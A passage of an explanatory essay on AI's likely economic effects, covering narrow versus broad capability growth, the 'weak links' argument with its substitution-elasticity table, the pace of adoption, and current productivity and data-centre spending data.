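Smith accepts that intelligence may have such limits but still expects large gains in productivity, from sources that don't require AI to be much cleverer than a person. Companies can run more copies of an AI system by building data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. AI might also find regularities too complicated for a person to grasp, as it did with language. And it could learn the small tricks that employees use but can't explain. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chip-making machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. He says nobody there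 could write down how the mirrors are made, but AI that analysed sensor data from a factory might rediscover such methods by trial and error.

### Getting better only at tasks a computer can check

AI research might also accelerate without a matching rise in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues model this by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so this feedback loop can accelerate while broad capability lags.

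Suppose efficiency doubles once a year, and each doubling raises both narrow and broad capability by 10 per cent. Later, AI-driven research makes efficiency double four times a year. Each doubling still raises narrow capability by 10 per cent, but now raises broad capability by only 2 per cent. Narrow capability then grows by 46 per cent a year and broad capability by 8 per cent, slightly less than before the acceleration.

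In the model, broad capability accelerates only if the research loop strengthens faster than this link weakens. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens the link by 0.3 per cent, the same rise must increase the rate of improvement by more than 1.3 per cent. The usual threshold is 1 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. Progress would be fastest where AI can try something, check the result automatically and try again, as in software, games and mathematics. They imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields, which a shortage of data could hold back. But narrow progress could also spill over into other areas. For instance, an AI system built to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn efficiently on the job, which would help it in almost any occupation.

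The main capability indices can't show which of these is happening, because most of their tasks have checkable answers. A better test would track successive models on months-long work that experts have to judge, such as managing a project or running a laboratory. If scores on that work rose as fast as programming scores, progress would be broad. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data linking the tasks firms give to AI with the firms' output, to show whether each gain in capability adds more to output than the last. Sales figures are less useful, since AI companies could earn a great deal from programmers alone.

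### Weak links

Even broad progress may add little to output while people still do some essential tasks slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

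The size of the effect depends on σ, the measure of how easily one input can replace another, applied here to the tasks that make up the economy. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of output, and everything else stays the same. If σ is below 1, output is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − s)^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of the economy in unlimited supply | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.2 |
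|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |

In a talk on the same subject, Jones concludes that infinite software would make the US only 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of its economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) includes another of his examples, in which replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 per cent. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

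The two columns differ so much that the dispute is largely about σ, whose value economists have not settled. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* but note that estimates fall on both sides of 1. If σ is above 1, an unlimited supply of even one task would make output unlimited. The table also assumes that workers stay in their old tasks. If labour were the only input, and everyone whose task AI took over moved to the remaining half of tasks and was equally productive there, both figures in the 50 per cent row would double.

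Weak links can become stronger. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their later growth in total factor productivity. They attribute most growth to machines taking on new tasks, and relatively little to machines getting better at tasks they already did. They call part of their method "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year.

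When Jones and Tonetti project historical patterns of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If they instead assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. Even at 13 per cent, output would double in under six years, instead of the 35 it takes at the long-run US rate of 2 per cent. Jones's argument is therefore mainly about timing, and he expects AI to change the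 world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Harm from AI could change society profoundly before AI does much for output, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. Jones worries that someone could use AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Does adoption have to take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread through the economy. In their view, better models are only the first stage. Companies then have to build useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work and rules. How long these later stages take depends on how quickly institutions change, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and new methods need careful testing.

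Electricity is the standard precedent for a technology that was slow to transform the economy. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who called the factory built around the electric dynamo "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". The transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. Self-driving cars have also been slow to spread. Jones dates their start to a robot-car race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

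Unlike the dynamo, AI can help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and suggest a better way to organise the work. Smith expects it to help lagging firms catch up with the leaders by spreading know-how that used to stay inside one company. New firms could also start out built around AI and take customers from older ones.

That reply works best where the obstacle is a shortage of skill. AI can draft an application for a new drug or power line, but patients still have to take the drug for months, and regulators have to approve the application. AI also can't create land. The most plausible result is fast adoption in office work and software, and much slower adoption wherever law, safety or construction limits the pace.

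### What the economic data show so far

The clearest effect of AI on the US economy so far comes from building data centres. Spending on them and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that this spending has added only about 0.3 per cent of GDP, because the US imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

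Those figures measure demand, and the result would be the same if nobody used the data centres. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, also finds small effects and attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. It reports that use of AI is growing fast, but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* casts doubt on a technology boom, because the apparent boom disappears when the productivity figures are adjusted for working hours or for how intensively firms use their capacity.

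Company executives see little effect either. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. The question covered a period when AI was mostly much weaker than it is now, so the answers are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

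GDP also misses some of the benefit. In experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people wanted so much money to give up AI chatbots that the estimated value to users far exceeded the companies' revenue. But a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would eventually be obvious in output despite these omissions.

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper was published by Anthropic's institute, set out three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each is. AI raises US GDP by 1.6 per cent in the first, 8.3 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third. In the third scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Even then, faster research contributes little because scientists still have to do physical work, but the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Almost all of the disruption to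 jobs and wages comes after 2027, so the quiet labour market of 2026 fits the mildest and most extreme scenarios equally well.
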